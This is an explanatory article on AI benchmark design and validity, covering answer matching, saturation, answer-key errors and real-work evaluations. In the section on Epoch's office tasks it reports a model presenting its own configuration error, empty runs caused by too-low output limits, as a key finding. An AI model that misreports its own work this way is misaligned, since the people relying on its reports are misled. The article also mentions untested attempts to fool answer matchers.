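Chandak and colleagues proposed removing the options entirely, using a method called answer matching. The model gets only the question and writes its own answer. A second language model, the matcher, then gets the question, that answer, and the correct option from the original test as a reference. It checks whether the two answers mean the same thing, so "seventeen and a half minutes" would match "17.5 minutes". The matcher doesn't need to be able to solve the problem, whereas an LLM judge, which has no reference answer, more or less does.

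They first tried this on the hardest questions in MATH, where a program can reliably check free-form answers. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and measured how often each grading method gave the same verdict as the program on the same question.

Raw agreement would be a poor measure. Suppose a model gets 70% of the questions right and a useless grader marks everything correct. The grader agrees with the truth 70% of the time. Chandak and colleagues therefore used Scott's π, which discounts the agreement that chance would produce:

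π = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), with Pₑ = m² + (1 − m)²

Pₒ is the observed agreement, and m is the average of the two shares marked correct. π is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. For the useless grader, m is (1 + 0.7)/2 = 0.85, so Pₑ is 0.745 and π is about −0.18.

| Way of grading on MATH | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Rating the probability of each option separately | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
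| Judging each option true or false on its own | 0.43 |
| LLM judge (DeepSeek-V3) | 0.72 |
| Answer matching with a small model (Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
| Answer matching with DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |

Average accuracy can be misleading. The model scored about 50% with the true-or-false method, close to its 52% with answer matching, but the two methods often marked different questions as correct.

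The contrast between 0.26 and 0.97 is a little unfair to multiple choice. The matcher and the checking program graded the same written answer, while the multiple-choice score came from a separate attempt, and a model that takes the same test twice won't get exactly the same questions right. But this random variation should produce errors in both directions equally. In 85% of the disagreements, the model was right with options and wrong without them, and in the other 15% it was the reverse, so random variation can explain at most about 30% of the disagreements.

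MATH answers are numbers and formulas. To test the method on answers in ordinary language, two of the researchers hand-graded about 800 answers each from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. The answers came from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B. The graders used web searches and calculators, and accepted numerical answers within 1% of the reference. The best matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Multiple choice and LLM judges agreed with the human graders clearly less well.

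This is good evidence that a language model can match answers to a reference, but weaker evidence that the grades are right. The human graders weren't experts in every subject, and they also graded by comparing each answer with the reference. If the reference is wrong, they and the model will make the same mistake.

### Lower scores, different rankings, similar costs

Chandak and colleagues then compared 17 models with and without options, using only questions that the graders considered suitable for both. Removing the options lowered scores on GPQA Diamond by more than 20 points, and the best models got about 60% without them. For a model that can produce 60% of the answers, about 10 points of the drop come from losing lucky guesses. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the 60% doesn't indicate what a current model would score.

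The ranking changed too. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 27B and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output fell considerably. On GPQA Diamond, WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout dropped, while small commercial models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to rise. Chandak and colleagues suggest this is because companies tune the commercial models for chat, where nobody supplies options. Swapping one matcher for another caused no statistically significant change in rank.

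These changes are larger than the effect of deleting questions with shortcuts, which did not change the ranking of ten strong models. The two results are compatible because deleting those questions removes one use of the options, but a model can still check its result against the options on the remaining questions. GPQA Diamond also has only 126 suitable questions, so chance alone can easily move a score of 60% on them by 4 points.

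Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, even with a large matcher, and cost less with Llama 4 Scout as the matcher. Reading a short answer adds little to the cost of a test, because most of that cost comes from the text the tested model writes. Models wrote more when they had options, because they often reworked a problem after checking their result against the list.

The comparison doesn't include the work of finding suitable questions. For GPQA Diamond, two people each spent about five minutes on each of 198 questions, about 33 hours in total, including grading the answers. This work only has to be done once, and Chandak and colleagues have published the resulting sets so that others needn't repeat it.

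They did not test whether a model could fool the matcher, for example with a vague answer or several answers at once. Until someone tests this, they suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores. A model that scores very well with a matcher but poorly on multiple choice would deserve a closer look.

### What the options add besides clues

Removing the options can lower a model's score because the model was relying on them to avoid solving the problem, but also because the question is less precise without them. The drop is therefore an uncertain measure of that reliance.

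The MMLU-Pro biology question with the unusually long correct option asks which components of eukaryotic cells (the kind that animals and plants have) are missing from bacteria. The reference answer lists six, including the nuclear membrane and the endoplasmic reticulum. A biologist who replied "a nucleus and mitochondria" would be correct but would fail, because Chandak and colleagues told their graders to accept an answer only if it covered everything in the reference. Someone who could see the ten options would know how long a list to give.

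The nitrogen question has a similar problem, because it doesn't state explicitly that the total includes the surroundings. A student who got Gemma's answer of 2.89 and didn't see it among the options would realise that the question meant something else. The options therefore help partly with the physics and partly with the wording, and the score can't separate the two.

Chandak and colleagues knew about this problem and removed the many vague questions. They used DeepSeek-V3 to cut MMLU-Pro from about 12,000 questions to 5,500. They then took 800 of those, spread across subjects, and rejected 307 that were still too vague, had more than one right answer, or left the two graders unsure. They also rejected 72 of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond.

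The remaining questions lean towards science and engineering, where the answer is often a number. Law, psychology and history lost the most questions. The study by Raman and colleagues has the same slant because its program could grade only answers with a fixed form. It had to leave out free answers to a law question whose options each gave a ruling and a reason. The measured gaps are therefore fair for problems with one short answer, but they are weak evidence of how much options inflate scores in law or history. Balepur and colleagues, who traced the history of the format, want to improve multiple-choice tests with methods from educational testing rather than abandon them. The difficulty of automatically grading free answers in subjects like law is a practical reason to do so.

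Removing the options also doesn't turn a test of memory into a test of reasoning, as SimpleQA illustrates, though it can add reasoning to some questions. Without options to substitute into x³ − 4x = 15, a model needs its own way of solving the equation, even if it just tries small whole numbers. But naming the capital of Australia without a list is harder only because the model can't guess from the options or rule any out.

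## Do harder tests keep telling strong models apart?

Removing the answer options from GPQA Diamond cut scores by more than 20 points, which left more room to measure improvement. But models keep improving, and a fixed set of questions eventually stops separating the best models. This has happened to tests with and without answer options, including tests that require a lot of reasoning.

### How a test wears out

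Sometimes models learn the skill that a test measures. When MATH, a test without answer options, came out in 2021, GPT-2 solved 6.9% of its problems. Akhtar and colleagues report that by 2025, OpenAI's o3 solved 99.2% of MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, and the fifth-best model solved 98.2%. If such scores reflect real skill, saturation is good news because models can now do the task.

A model can get the same scores without the skill if it saw the test questions in training, a problem called contamination. Training data comes largely from the web, where the questions of most benchmarks are public. In earlier work reviewed by Akhtar and colleagues, Balloccu and colleagues estimated that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples. Deng and colleagues hid parts of real test questions and found that GPT-4 and Claude could fill in the gaps suspiciously well.

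A developer can also raise a model's score on a test without training on its questions, by choosing training data and prompts partly by how well they work on that test. The model then gets better at that kind of question. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, compared the results that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published for their models up to August 2025. Models that did well on existing tests of a skill often did worse when a new test of the same skill came out. The new test may have been harder, or the old scores may have been inflated, and the published scores don't show which.

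Wrong answers in the key also limit how high a score can go. Gema and colleagues rechecked 5,700 MMLU questions in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2025) and estimated that 6.5% contained an error, though some of these were unclear questions rather than wrong keys. Suppose the key to a test is wrong for 6% of the questions. A model that answers every question correctly scores only 94%. More generally,

score = 0.94 × a + 0.06 × w

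where a is the model's accuracy on the sound questions and w is how often it gives the wrong answer that the key expects. Model A gets 99% of the sound questions right and never agrees with a wrong key, so it scores 93%. Model B gets only 98% of them right but agrees with the wrong keys 30% of the time, perhaps because it saw them in training or makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote them. It scores 94% and ranks above the better model.

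Adding questions doesn't solve this. With 14,000 questions, about the size of MMLU, the standard error of the difference between two such scores is only 0.3 points. But if 6% of the answer keys are still wrong, model B still scores higher.

### What 60 benchmarks show

Akhtar and colleagues looked for properties that make a benchmark last. They recorded 14 properties of 60 text-only benchmarks, including age, number of questions, answer format and who wrote the questions. Then they calculated how tightly the top five models were bunched on each one:

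SE = √{[s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n}

S = exp(−[(s₁ − s₅) / SE]²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, n is the number of questions, and SE estimates how much the gap between the two scores could vary by chance. S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with SE. On MATH-500 the gap is 1 point and SE is 3.4 points, so S is 0.92.

Akhtar and colleagues count a benchmark as highly saturated if S is at least 0.7, and 29 of the 60 were. This count is rough because it depends on how the formula uses the number of questions, n. The formula divides by √n where the usual one divides by n, so it treats the 500 questions of MATH-500 as about 22. The team chose √n to keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results. Using n would lower the count, and when they tried it, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of their five saturation levels. The order of the benchmarks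 changed much less.

The index also measures only how close the top scores are to each other, though the definition of saturation requires them to be near the highest achievable score as well. LiveBench, which regularly gets new questions, has an S of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and the scores of better models might spread out again.

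Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, partly because a larger n makes the SE in the formula smaller.

Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. This is some evidence that careful writing helps, although the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, which weakens the comparison. Keeping the test questions secret made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions, which is too few to rule out a benefit.

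Answer format made no meaningful difference to saturation either. The comparison covered 28 benchmarks with closed formats, such as multiple choice, and 31 with open answers, and the two groups were similar in age. In slides for a 2026 machine-learning conference, Akhtar and colleagues call it a myth that open formats protect against saturation. They also warn that saturation is most harmful when a test has known flaws, because people may wrongly believe that a question about a model's abilities is settled.

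This result is about test format and doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Of the 60 benchmarks, those without answer options include both TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge, and FrontierMath, which tests research-level mathematics. The result is still evidence against the idea that a test will keep telling strong models apart for longer just because it has no answer options.

Deveci and Ataman found a similar turnover among 52 benchmarks that developers present as tests of reasoning. At least one model had scored above 80% on 27 of them. Of the other 25, 15 dated from 2025 and eight from 2024. Models had passed 80% on most tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, but on few that involved programming or tool use. That may be a point in favour of agentic tasks, though an 80% threshold is a cruder measure of saturation than the one Akhtar and colleagues used.

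### From MMLU to FrontierMath

Students collected almost 16,000 questions for MMLU from practice exams and other free online sources. They did not filter out questions that models could already answer, and had little need to in 2020, when the largest GPT-3 model scored 44%. The best models now score above 90%, close to the limit set by errors in the test.

MMLU-Pro followed in 2024. It dropped any MMLU question that more than four of eight weaker models got right and added questions from other sources. Even with ten options per question, GPT-4o scored 73% at the start, which left little room for later models to improve. By the end of 2025, the best models scored about 90%. Scores near the top may also be unreliable, because many of the questions Balepur and colleagues sampled had more than one correct option.

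GPQA came out in November 2023, slightly before MMLU-Pro, but its first scores were much lower, with GPT-4 at 39%. A second expert tried each question and suggested changes, and another expert then tried the revised version. In 2025 the top five models in Akhtar and colleagues' data scored between 83% and 88% on GPQA Diamond, and the best score is now above 96%. Models could hardly score that high if many of the answers marked as correct were wrong, unless they had memorised the errors. GPQA Diamond includes only questions on which both experts agreed with the marked answer, which probably helped it tell strong models apart for longer.

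*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the exam of the same name (HLE) as "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". The organisers, the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, dropped the word "final" when they published the exam in *Nature* as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

Nearly 1,000 contributors wrote the questions, and the organisers offered $500,000 in prizes: $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Contributors first had to try their questions on leading models. An open-answer question qualified only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question still qualified if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 qualifying questions, which people with graduate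 degrees then reviewed. Scale AI says the first public release had 3,000 questions. The final set has 2,500. About 24% are multiple choice, with at least five options each, and the rest have short answers that a second model checks against the answer key.

The first scores ranged from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 8.5% for DeepSeek-R1. They were low partly by design, because the organisers had used GPT-4o and several other models to screen the questions. GPT-5 later reached 25%, and by early 2026 Gemini 3 Pro had reached 40% on the text-only questions.

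FrontierMath, which Epoch AI released in November 2024, has no multiple-choice questions. More than 60 mathematicians wrote hundreds of original problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Other mathematicians reviewed them, and Epoch keeps most of them secret. Each answer is a number or another mathematical object that a program can check and a model is very unlikely to guess. At first, every model solved less than 2% of the problems. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 40% for GPT-5.2 on the main set, which excludes a harder tier added later.

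| Test | Released | Answer format | Best score at release | Later best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2020 | 4 options | 44% | above 90% |
| GPQA Diamond | 2023 | 4 options | 39% | 96% (late 2026) |
| MMLU-Pro | 2024 | up to 10 options | 73% | about 90% (end of 2025) |
| FrontierMath | 2024 | open | under 2% | 40% (end of 2025) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2025 | 76% open | 8.5% | 40% (early 2026) |

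### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Keeping only the questions that models get wrong also raises the share of bad questions in a test. Suppose contributors submit 100 questions, five of which have wrong answer keys, and models can solve 76 of the other 95. Removing those 76 leaves 19 sound questions. All five bad questions are likely to remain too, because correct answers to them are marked wrong. If they do, the share of questions with wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%.

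The reviewers were not expected to check every solution in full. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, later examined the chemistry and biology questions. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the company judged about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading based on published research.

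The organisers' estimates were lower. They had students from leading US universities work through samples of 200 questions and discussed the disputed ones with their writers. They estimated that experts would disagree with the answer key on 15.4% of the public questions. For a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, the figure was about 18%, but it rose to 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question. Much of the difference from FutureHouse's result may therefore come from how many experts must object before a question is flagged.

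The organisers also argue that some outside reviewers misunderstood the multiple-choice questions. Some questions ask only for the most plausible of the listed options, but the reviewers looked for an answer that the literature supported on its own. Reading the questions as the organisers do makes the answer key easier to justify, but it also makes the score depend more on which options are listed.

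Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam for the Chinese company Alibaba in *HLE-Verified*. They accepted 668 questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Not all 1,143 had wrong answer keys, because many revisions corrected only the wording or the worked solution, which doesn't affect the score.

One revised question is about a technique in which one language model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects each piece. The question is how often the second model accepts the draft if the two models are identical. The original answer was less than 100%, because different computing routines introduce small numerical differences. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, which is correct in theory, but an engineer who had watched the system run might reasonably prefer the original answer.

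On the revised exam, scores rose by roughly 8 to 12 points. Gemini 3 Pro went from 40% to 48%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 25% to 36%. On questions where the revision had changed the problem or the answer, scores rose from 8–20% to 43–52%. Some of this gain could come from new answer keys that favor the answers models tend to give, because Zhai and colleagues used leading models to check answers and suggest repairs, although human experts made the final decisions.

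The seven models with published scores finished in the same order on both versions, except that the revision broke a tie. So the errors had made all the models look weaker but had barely affected their ranking. Errors would matter more at the top of the scale, because the best models would have few other questions left on which to differ.

### Does difficulty or format buy the extra time?

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) calls the usual recipe for reasoning tests obsolete. That recipe is text-only problems that are easy to grade and that human experts can solve within several hours. The essay describes its main example, GPQA, as a test with "remarkable staying power" that is now clearly saturated, and says many other reasoning tests in science, mathematics and coding are saturated too. It recommends giving up at least one part of the recipe, for instance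 by setting much longer tasks.

This is one researcher's judgement, not a new measurement, but it fits the record of MATH and GPQA. The recipe also includes short maths problems without answer options, because a program can grade a number about as easily as a multiple-choice letter. An evaluator who replaces a multiple-choice test with short open answers is therefore still using the recipe that Epoch considers obsolete.

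Epoch still sees a use for reasoning tests. When a model fails at a long practical task, a separate reasoning test can help show whether poor reasoning was the cause. Strong models also still get some simple problems wrong. GPT-5.5 Pro regularly missed one question from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, although people get that question wrong too. Epoch expects these mistakes to matter little in practice, because a model working on a larger task will probably catch many of them.

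Adding answer options or switching to open answers widens the range of possible scores, but much of the added range is at the bottom of the scale. On a four-option test with 6% wrong keys, scores run from about 25% for blind guessing to 94% for a perfect model, a range of 69 points. The range is 84 points with ten options and about 94 with open answers. The extra points help separate weak models, but saturation is a problem at the top of the scale. Strong models also lose points when they can no longer check their work against the options, as they did on GPQA Diamond. This gives testers a one-time increase in room to measure improvement, but later models can still reach the top.

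Harder tests seem to keep telling strong models apart for longer, mainly because scores start lower. Scores on GPQA Diamond rose from 39% to 88% in about 20 months, while scores on Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath each rose by 30 to 40 points in about a year. All three rose by roughly two to three points a month, and at that pace a test that starts 30 points lower stays useful for about a year longer. This is only a rough guide, because a point on one test isn't equivalent to a point on another and progress isn't steady.

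Tasks that models carry out can also become less useful for comparing them. In SWE-bench Verified, a model repairs faults in real software, and a program then tests the repaired code. Akhtar and colleagues note that OpenAI stopped using the benchmark after finding that the tests rejected correct repairs in many of the tasks that models often failed. Scores also depended increasingly on whether a model had seen the software projects in training.

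Harder questions are also harder to check, because fewer people know enough to judge the answers. In several cases, the reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam could confirm an answer only because one of them knew of something the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper.

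## Do test scores predict how well a model does real work?

A test that distinguishes between strong models may still give a higher score to the one that is worse at a particular job. This depends on the test's predictive validity, which is how well its scores predict results outside the test. Predictive validity differs from construct validity, which is whether the test measures what its makers say it measures.

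A test can measure a skill well without predicting job performance, or the reverse. An arithmetic exam measures arithmetic well, but if every applicant for an accounting job can do sums, the exam won't show who will make a good accountant. If applicants who spell well also make fewer errors in the accounts, a spelling test would predict performance without measuring accounting skill.

A test can also rank models correctly without predicting how much work they will complete. Suppose three models score 90%, 80% and 70% on a test, then complete 15%, 8% and 6% of the jobs they are given. The order is the same, but someone who read the test scores as completion rates would expect the best model to finish 90% of its jobs instead of 15%.

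In *Intelligence Testing*, an interview with Bowman and Schiefer of Anthropic from the time of GPT-4, Bowman said he knew of no test that was unsaturated, correlated with a model's usefulness and comparable across laboratories. Anthropic therefore used a mixture of broad benchmarks and internal tests. Broad benchmarks such as MMLU were often far removed from anything people wanted the models for. Internal tests were closer to real use, but their results were hard to compare with those of other companies.

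### What benchmark makers check

Most benchmark makers don't compare their tests with anything more realistic. For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced a new language-model benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Those papers came from a search of 46,114 published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

| What the benchmark's makers did | Share of the 445 |
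|---|---|
| Defined the ability they were testing | 78% |
| Gave evidence that the test measures it | 53% |
| Compared the test with similar benchmarks | 35% |
| Reported a human baseline (people's scores on the same tasks) | 32% |
| Compared the test with a more realistic setting | 31% |
| Used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models | 16% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

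Comparing a test with a more realistic setting is the closest to a check of predictive validity, but the comparison may only discuss how the two differ. Contested ideas such as harmlessness made up 48% of the definitions, so it is unclear what a score for them should predict.

The review gives an example of how a test without answer options can mislead. Students take the AIME, an American mathematics competition, without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on AIME problems therefore doesn't predict how well it will handle larger numbers, which are harder for language models. Of the 445 benchmarks, 46% used free answers at least in part, compared with 40% for multiple choice, so these weaknesses are not limited to multiple choice.

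The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because two experts reviewing the same paper agreed only moderately, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is full agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference.

### Office work at Epoch AI

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks that its own staff do, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). It graded the results with a rubric, a written list of criteria, and held the models to the standard it expects of employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026).

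The models may have met the easier criteria and missed the hard ones, so meeting two thirds of the criteria doesn't put them two thirds of the way to doing the job. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Someone at Epoch would have had to notice the mistake and redo the analysis, however good the rest of the work was.

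In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong reports results that Epoch published in November for newer models. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks.

On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. They did better at analysing a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor.

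No model passed any task, partly because of how Epoch chooses its tasks. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If an evaluator drops tasks once models can do them, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models seem unable to do.

The 17-point gap also comes from only 11 tasks. A model that falls 60 points behind on three of them and ties on the rest ends up 16 points behind overall. The gap is still large enough to matter to Epoch, but another office with different work might find a smaller gap or one in the other direction.

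### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which also organised Humanity's Last Exam, built it from 240 freelance projects that professionals had already completed for pay. The projects include 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements, audio and data analysis. A model gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the model's work is at least as good as the professional's.

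One client wanted a new version of an engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone instead of an emerald-cut one. The AI had to produce a 3D model of the ring and photorealistic images of it in rose and yellow gold. Claude Fable 5 did much better than earlier AI models, but the ring's prongs were crudely rounded, and the evaluators would not have accepted the work from a professional.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Fable 5. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

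GPT-6 Astra answers nearly every question on GPQA Diamond correctly but matches a paid professional on only about one freelance project in five. GPQA Diamond scores also reflect little of the recent progress. The best score rose by about 8 points between 2025 and late 2026, while the best automation rate on freelance projects rose by 39 points.

The lack of answer options in the freelance projects can't explain much of this difference. The projects also take longer, require professional software and can fail because of a single visible flaw. GPQA was also not presented as a test of skills such as jewellery design.

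Some of the rise in automation rates comes from better elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance. For its newer results, the Center for AI Safety gave each model up to 24 hours per project and a computer with more than 30 professional applications. It also added a second agent that reviewed each draft as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. The Center says this review improved the results, so the difference from the 2025 scores reflects changes in the test setup as well as better models.

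### Patients who ask a model for advice

In all these tests the model works alone, but many people use a model to help them make decisions. The result then also depends on what they tell the model and what they do with its reply.

Andrew Bean, the first author of the benchmark review, led a randomised trial of this at the University of Oxford, reported in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). The trial gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

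When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure. Users often left out details that the model needed, and they didn't always take up its correct suggestions.

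Removing the answer options from a medical exam would not have revealed this problem, because the models had produced their own answers when they worked alone. Conversations with simulated patients did not predict it either. The researchers had to watch people use the models to find it, as testers also do in uplift studies of laboratory work.

These three models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. That could narrow the gap, but a test that gives the model the full case at the start can't show whether the gap has narrowed.

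### Measuring work in hours

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts.

METR finds this point by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures. It can be written as

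P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For a model with a horizon of four hours and b equal to 1, the chance of success is 80% on a one-hour task, 50% on a four-hour task and 20% on a 16-hour task.

A model with a four-hour horizon would fail half of four-hour tasks, so the horizon doesn't mean that an employer can leave it alone for half a day. Many jobs need reliability closer to 99%. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If the curve with b equal to 1 held that far out, a model with a 27-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 16 minutes.

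The longest time horizon of any public model is now about 27 hours, measured on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It was about one hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted the same tasks.

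The full title of their report adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is that the tasks are now too short. Most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and such tasks can't be used to measure a horizon of 27 hours. METR has had to build longer ones, and timing a skilled person on a week-long task means paying that person for a week.

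The estimates also change with the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January and re-estimated the same models' horizons, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89.

Much valuable work also has no answer that a program can check. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when it judges their work as a whole instead of using an automatic check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, for the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, though Kinniment and colleagues see progress on tasks that are hard to score.

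Time horizons don't predict how well models do across the range of freelance work. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects in the Remote Labor Index by how long professionals had taken to complete them, the models' success rate did not fall as the projects got longer. Models took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a professional does quickly. A manager therefore can't use a 27-hour horizon to predict which jobs a model will complete.

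### Scores that rise together

There is good evidence that models that do well on one test also tend to do well on most others, at least when the models differ a lot. A few hours of automatically marked questions may therefore rank them in nearly the same order as months of hand-graded projects would.

The Epoch Capabilities Index depends on it. Epoch gives each model a single number for ability, C, and each benchmark a number for difficulty, D, and chooses them so that the following curve comes as close as possible to the published scores:

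score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here *a* describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker from stronger models. METR uses the same type of curve, but it estimates a test's difficulty from the time people need, while Epoch estimates it from the models' scores. If strength in mathematics were unrelated to strength in programming, no single number per model could reproduce scores on both.

*BenchMIRT*, from the non-profit research institute Ai2, looked for such patterns without assuming that there was only one ability. Ai2 applied a statistical method to the results of 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, and gave it no information about what the benchmarks were meant to measure. Each time Ai2 ran it, the method found two main dimensions, which corresponded to general reasoning and safety.

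The benchmarks of general reasoning included MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which have answer options, and MATH, which has none. This supports using multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for free-response questions. It gives much less support for using them as a stand-in for office work, because these benchmarks consist of short, self-contained problems. Safety was a separate dimension, so a model's rank on reasoning is also a poor guide to whether it will refuse a harmful request.

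The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that benchmark rankings are more trustworthy than scores. In the Quanta Magazine interview *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he describes benchmarks as badly broken but fixable, and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". He thinks such flawed tests could still drive so much progress because models tend to keep the same order when the questions change, even though their scores change.

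In 2019 researchers collected new photographs for ImageNet, a test of image recognition, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking hardly changed. The original scores had overstated the models' accuracy on new photographs, but researchers who used them to decide which model was better had mostly decided correctly.

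Language models complicate this because their developers prepare them for particular tests to different degrees. Hardt and colleagues found that benchmarks often rank language models differently, but that the rankings agree much better if every model first gets the same training for the test. Published leaderboards don't include this training, so their rankings are less trustworthy than ImageNet's. Removing the answer options was enough to reorder some models.

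### How far apart the models are

Rankings are least reliable among models of similar strength. Suppose each test score is the sum of a model's general ability and something specific to that test. Let G be the spread (standard deviation) of general ability among the models, and S the spread of the specific part. The correlation between two such tests is then

r = G² / (G² + S²)

Suppose a model's score on each of two tests depends on general ability, which affects both, and on factors specific to each test. Across a hundred models from very weak to very strong, general ability might have a standard deviation of 20 points and the test-specific factors 5 points, which gives a correlation of 0.94 between the tests. Among a handful of leading models, the standard deviation of general ability might be only 3 points. If the test-specific factors still vary as much, the correlation falls to 0.26,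 and the order of models on one test is a poor guide to their order on the other. These numbers are invented, but the effect is general. A study of 100 varied models will make tests look more interchangeable than they are for someone choosing between the top two.

Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had similar scores on Epoch's index and tied at 65% on its work tasks, so in October the index was a good guide to performance on those tasks. Their successors also scored about the same on the index, but their scores on the work tasks were 17 points apart.

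The ranking of models can also depend on the subject. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra 166 on the overall index and Fable 5.1 164. On the software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. A company that used the overall index to choose a model for programming would have picked the weaker one.

Tests with longer, more realistic tasks also rank models differently. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. It ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, though it found the model bad at software engineering. On Epoch's work tasks, the same model had been well behind Fable 5.2. Both tests cover professional work, but in different professions.

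### Choosing a model and trusting it with a job

A company that has already decided to use a model mostly needs to know how the candidates rank. It can use a cheap index to cut a list of fifty to three, because most of the fifty will be far apart. The index is least able to separate the three that remain, so the company can try them on a sample of its own work, and it will probably lose little if it still picks the second-best.

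A company deciding whether to give a job to a model needs to know how well the model can do that job, not just how it ranks against other models. A laboratory checking whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon also needs more than a ranking, because a model ranked first may be unable to help and one ranked fifth may be able to.

The Center for AI Safety encountered this difference when it tried to replace its human evaluators with an automated judge. The judge was an AI agent that opened the model's work and the professional's, then decided whether a client would accept the model's. The Center adjusted the judge's strictness on four earlier models until it accepted about the same share of projects as the human evaluators did, roughly 3%. The Center then tried the judge on two newer models.

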